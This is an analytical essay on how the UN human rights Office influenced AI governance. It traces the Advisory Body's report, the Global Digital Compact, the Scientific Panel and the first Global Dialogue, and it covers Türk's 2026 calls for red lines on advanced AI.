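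The Association for Progressive Communications (2024), an international network that works on digital rights, asked for human rights "at the centre" of any improvements. It wanted due diligence for all technological innovation and a halt to development beyond a set threshold of risk. The final report includes neither, although Box 15 makes risk thresholds an early topic for the policy dialogue. The association was also wary of a new UN organ. It feared more bureaucracy and tight budgets, and thought existing bodies might be able to do the work with better coordination. The members' choice of a small coordinating office rather than an agency was close to this position, so it did not disappoint all of civil society.

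### Why matching language is weak evidence

The wording of the phrase about human rights at the centre of AI governance can't show whether the members were listening to the Office or to others who made the same request. The phrase matches what Türk had been saying since July 2023, but the Association for Progressive Communications used nearly the same words in a document addressed to the Advisory Body in May 2024. The Australian Human Rights Commission had also used them before the members first met.

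Some of these groups had held their views for years. ARTICLE 19 published a report on AI, privacy and free expression with Privacy International in April 2018, two years before the Office held its seminar on AI and privacy. Much of the vocabulary is older still, since everyone involved was drawing on the same treaties. The members may also have been influenced by Guterres, who had appointed them. At the launch in October 2023, he listed bias, surveillance and invasion of privacy among the possible harms of AI. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, called these harms human rights violations in its account of the event (*UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*).

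The Office may still have had an effect through its allies. AUDRi, a digital rights alliance, endorsed Türk's call for a global agreement on regulating AI in its *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (July 2023). ARTICLE 19 cited his speech and the Office's 2021 report, and AlgorithmWatch quoted both Türk and his predecessor, Michelle Bachelet. The Office gave these groups arguments and some official authority, which they used to make their case to the Advisory Body.

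This indirect route is plausible, but it seems to have worked poorly for specific requests. The requests that Derechos Digitales took most directly from the Office were impact assessments, bans and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, and the members adopted none of them as general recommendations. They did adopt the broad commitment, which they had already made in December 2023 and which almost everyone supported.

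The passage on technical standards is the main exception, because there the members linked a specific criticism to one of the Office's documents. But the Office may not have brought it to their attention, since ARTICLE 19 had raised the effect of technical standards on human rights a year earlier and credited the point to Türk.

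## The Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the Office's place in them

Governments acted on two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations within a year of its final report. They created an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a forum for states and others, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But they negotiated the terms themselves, and the resolution that established both does not mention the Office.

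### The Global Digital Compact and the advisory service

Governments first committed to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the *Global Digital Compact*, adopted on 22 September 2024. The Advisory Body's final report was published too close to that date to have been the negotiators' starting point, but they may have drawn on its interim report or on briefings from its members. The Compact refers directly to one of the final recommendations, a global fund for AI, which governments asked the Secretary-General to take into account when he drew up options for voluntary financing. He was still pressing for the fund in July 2026.

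In the Compact's chapter on AI, governments promised to pursue the benefits and reduce the risks "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law". In the more specific chapter on human rights, which covers all digital technology, they committed to safeguards that include human rights due diligence, oversight and remedies. They also called on technology companies to carry out due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life cycle. The Advisory Body had left these tools out of its main proposals, so the Compact is closer to the Office's position on this point.

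The Office had tried to influence these negotiations. In a public submission on the Compact, it asked governments to put human rights at the centre of digital development. The adopted text partly fits that request, but governments may have taken due diligence directly from the UN Guiding Principles rather than from the submission.

The Compact gave less to the Office itself. It acknowledges the Office's "ongoing efforts" to run an advisory service that provides expert advice on human rights in the digital space on request. The service must operate "within existing mandate and with voluntary resources", so the Office got neither new powers nor a share of the UN's regular budget for it. Civil society groups regretted that negotiators had weakened this paragraph, in a joint letter of July 2024 published by ECNL (2024), a European non-profit law centre. They feared that the Office's guidance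 on technology would "gather dust on the shelf". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, also reports that the negotiators scaled back the Office's role. An article from CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, is more positive and calls the Compact's mention of the service an innovation.

The service has grown slowly. According to the United Nations' *Objective 3.2*, a progress page for the Compact, the Office planned to pilot advice on a narrow range of topics in 2025 and expand more broadly in 2026 if it could raise the money. Türk said in July 2026 that the service "was set up under the Global Digital Compact", but the relevant paragraph of the Compact only acknowledges existing efforts.

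The dispute over this paragraph is better evidence of the Office's standing than any shared language about rights. Member states negotiated every line of the Compact, so the Office may have had little influence even on sentences it liked. The weakened paragraph at least shows that the Office's supporters could not get everything they wanted for it, but not which governments resisted or whether they objected to the Office, the cost or something else.

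### What governments changed

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the two new bodies. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they began with two consultations with member states, in January and February 2025, and one with other groups. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The adopted terms differ from the Advisory Body's proposals in several ways.

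| Feature | Advisory Body's proposal | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's output | Annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on emerging risks | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs if needed |
| Support | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat, with help from UN agencies | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions |
| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
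| Serious AI incidents | States share information voluntarily | No provision |
| Human rights in the panel's work | Human rights law helps to define risks | No provision |
| Human rights in the dialogue | States share practices that further human rights | One of seven themes |

The panel's 40 members, one more than the Advisory Body had, serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General chose the Advisory Body's members himself, but for the panel he recommends candidates from an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. The resolution bars UN employees, including the Office's staff, from membership. The panel may consult outside experts informally, so the Office's access to it is about as uncertain as its access to the Advisory Body was.

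The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can report that a use of AI is harming people but can't tell governments to ban it.

The Dialogue's seven themes include "respect for and protection and promotion of human rights". Governments wrote "promotion" where the Advisory Body had written "fulfilment"; "promotion" is common UN language but a vaguer demand. Another theme covers transparency, accountability and human oversight, all long-standing concerns of the Office. Listing human rights as a theme guaranteed the Office something to work on in Geneva, but it also made it easier for governments to leave human rights out when discussing the other themes.

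Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can address military AI, and the drafts became stricter about this during the summer of 2025. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only noted that the Compact's own commitments were non-military. The third draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth, of 17 July, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", wording that survived almost unchanged. The two bodies therefore can't take up the Advisory Body's clearest red line, on autonomous weapons.

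The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of the two bodies when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

### The panel's appointment and its preliminary report

The consensus of August 2025 did not last until the General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest.

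The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, including human rights. Separating AI from human rights in this way is awkward for the Office, which argues that software used by police and welfare agencies is already a human rights matter. The other speakers mostly discussed independence, balance between regions and the needs of developing countries. In the UN's summary of the meeting, no speaker asks for human rights expertise on the panel.

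According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. At least one member, Sonia Livingstone, is an expert on children's rights. The members released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July, less than five months after their appointment.

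The Advisory Body had suggested using human rights law as the general definition of AI risk, but the panel does not appear to do so. The United Nations lists seven domains in the report. One is "Human rights, information & democracy", and the economy and security have their own. This suggests that the panel treats rights as one area in which AI does good or harm, though the other six domains may also refer to human rights law.

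Livingstone's account of the findings supports this reading. According to the United Nations' *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026), she told the Dialogue that there was "mounting evidence of human rights violations", and that in many homes, schools, workplaces and communities it was much more compelling than the evidence of benefits to human rights. She said that in 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. These findings are useful to the Office because governments may find numbers from a scientific panel harder to dismiss than the same warning from a human rights official. But counting violations is different from applying the Office's legal tests to a particular use of AI.

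Not every rights group was satisfied with the report. The Manushya Foundation (2026) called it worse than a disappointment and complained that the panel had documented the concentration of capital in the AI market but then offered "technocratic, market-friendly remedies". Governments are partly to blame for that caution, because they had told the panel not to be prescriptive.

### The Office at the first Dialogue

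The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives attendance as over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk! gives it as more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The organisers had received 1,532 written submissions beforehand.

The Office was not part of the joint secretariat, which consisted of ITU, UNESCO, the Secretary-General's executive office and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Türk did not speak at the opening ceremony. The five speakers were the President of the General Assembly and one from each of the four secretariat members, including Guterres.

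The next morning, Türk gave the first speech in the session on human rights, transparency, accountability and oversight, one of four thematic discussions. The Office had prepared the session jointly with the World Bank, whose representative thanked it for "doing a lot of the heavy lifting", according to a United Nations transcript. Peggy Hicks, a director at the Office, opened and closed the session. The Office's role was much more visible than any on record from the Advisory Body's consultations.

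Türk compared AI with medicines, which go through years of trials before anyone can sell them, and asked whether AI was getting the same care. He repeated the Office's case for due diligence and impact assessments, and said human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change what a system does or to stop it. A caseworker who must approve hundreds of automated benefit decisions a day would not meet this standard.

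He also raised the use of AI in military systems, and Hicks mentioned the Office's work on autonomous weapons. Both subjects were outside the Dialogue's mandate. The Office evidently did not apply that limit to its own session, though a few remarks could not put military AI on the agenda.

The organisers polled the audience on priorities for the next two years, and the answers included clear legal obligations, red lines, independent audits and better access to remedies. These are close to the Office's own list, but people who choose a session on human rights are not a representative sample of the Dialogue, let alone of governments. Hicks asked how to get from these priorities to actual red lines, and suggested that countries or groups willing to declare their own should go first.

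The two Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the third as respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harm, which "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This covers every stage, as the Office had asked since 2023, but "considered" is weak because a company can consider human rights and then ignore them. None of the four areas mentions red lines, remedies or existing legal duties.

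In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions urged the Co-Chairs to acknowledge that human rights law already applies to AI, and to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. They found the discussion of human rights uneven across the four themes. They also asked for adequate funding for the Office, including its advisory service.

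The Office did some of its more practical work outside the formal programme. One project, which needed no agreement among governments, was on building human rights due diligence into the design of AI products. The Office's B-Tech Project and BSR, a business network, launched it at a separate meeting in Geneva on 8 July, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

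### The case for a forum that only talks

The Co-Chairs' summary is not a negotiated text, and no government has to act on it. The UN defends this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing and builds shared understanding over several years. Commentary on EJIL: Talk! also describes the Dialogue as a place to compare, contest and perhaps connect rules that governments have so far made in regional bodies or small clubs such as the G7.

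The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, wanted much more. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), sent in May, asked for minimum safeguards that would bind companies, including disclosure of risks before deployment, independent audits and structured attempts to make systems fail. It also called for governments to agree on when to pause or prohibit AI systems, and asked what leverage they would have if a major company refused to take part. The Dialogue gives them no obvious leverage. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* makes the narrower criticism that a summary nobody negotiated carries less political weight.

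The institute is right about what people harmed by AI need, but the first Dialogue had no mandate to provide it. A negotiation in July 2026 might also have gone badly for the Office. EJIL: Talk! reports that Türkiye, Japan, a group of states promoting AI capacity-building, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statements, and concludes that states disagree on the need for a rights-based approach. The Co-Chairs could include human rights among their four points because they did not need everyone's consent.

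Japan's statement shows that the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China in the February debate, cited human rights law in its own statement in July. Some members of the bloc may therefore be more receptive to the Office than the joint statement suggests.

Bargaining will be harder in 2027. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, and its Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" for the review of the Compact. According to commentary on EJIL: Talk!, access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. If so, the Office may achieve more by getting human rights into training and funding programmes than by seeking another general declaration.

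### Türk's call for red lines

Türk became much more alarmed about AI during 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, he repeated the Office's call for impact assessments and for companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles. He regarded inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from the rapid spread of AI, according to UN News (2026). He also warned that developers with little grasp of social and ethical principles could create a "Frankenstein's monster".

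On 7 September, he told the Human Rights Council that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk" (Reuters, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). The Next Web reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports that he also called for independent checks. On 14 September, he wrote an open letter to states and companies.

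The Advisory Body had left red lines and verification largely to a possible future agency, to be created if the danger grew. Türk wanted governments to act at once, without waiting for one. He also looked first to the countries with some control over advanced AI, whereas the Advisory Body had designed its proposals for the whole UN membership. His approach seems more practical, since a few governments could restrict the most powerful systems if they agreed. But the United States is one of those governments, and it had already objected to the UN's panel, a much milder measure.

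Türk also went beyond the Office's usual reasoning by citing the fears of people in the industry. The red lines he wanted would need technical evidence from elsewhere, perhaps the Scientific Panel.

No government or AI company is known to have published a reply to the letter. Türk's relations with the United States and Russia were already poor. He had won a second four-year term in July despite opposition from both countries, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). In the September speech, he also criticised deaths in US immigration custody and Russia's reported use of autonomous drones. Either government could have had reasons to oppose him that were unrelated to AI.

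Guterres made a similar demand on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Türk may have influenced him, but Guterres had been pushing for international governance of AI since before he appointed the Advisory Body. His deadline falls during the session in which the General Assembly will review the Compact and may decide the future of the panel and the Dialogue. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
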